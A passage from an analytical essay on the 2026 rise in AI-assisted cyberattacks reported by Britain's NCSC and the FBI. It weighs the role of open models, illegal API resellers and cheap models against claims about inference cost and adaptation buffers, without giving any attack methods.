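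Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers provide unauthorized access to models that companies run online, so the NCSC's finding does not separate the effect of open weights from that of stolen or resold access.

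The agencies also differ on what the tools add. The NCSC said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was otherwise out of reach. The FBI said Artex lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. Both can be right, because the tools save skilled hackers time and help beginners do work that would otherwise require training. By the standard of marginal risk, the clearest harm so far comes from more and faster attacks rather than new kinds of attack.

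None of these reports names the January 2025 version of R1, which was too weak as an agent to be a good choice for hacking. R1 contributed less directly, since NIST credits its release with driving the adoption of Chinese models, and the Flash models that attackers prefer come from the same company. The reports also do not show that reasoning, rather than low price and weak refusals, made those models useful. Because they concern hacking, they provide no evidence about the biological weapons that Amodei had tested for.

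The attackers' choice of cheap models counts against Leicht's hope that the cost of heavy inference would hold back people with little money. They got useful results without the most expensive models, and some stole the computing power they used.

The attacks also offer an early test of adaptation buffers. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The rise that the NCSC reported began about three months later. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw, but many organizations had not adopted it. The attacks are also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this could change if the makers of the next tools put more effort into stealth.
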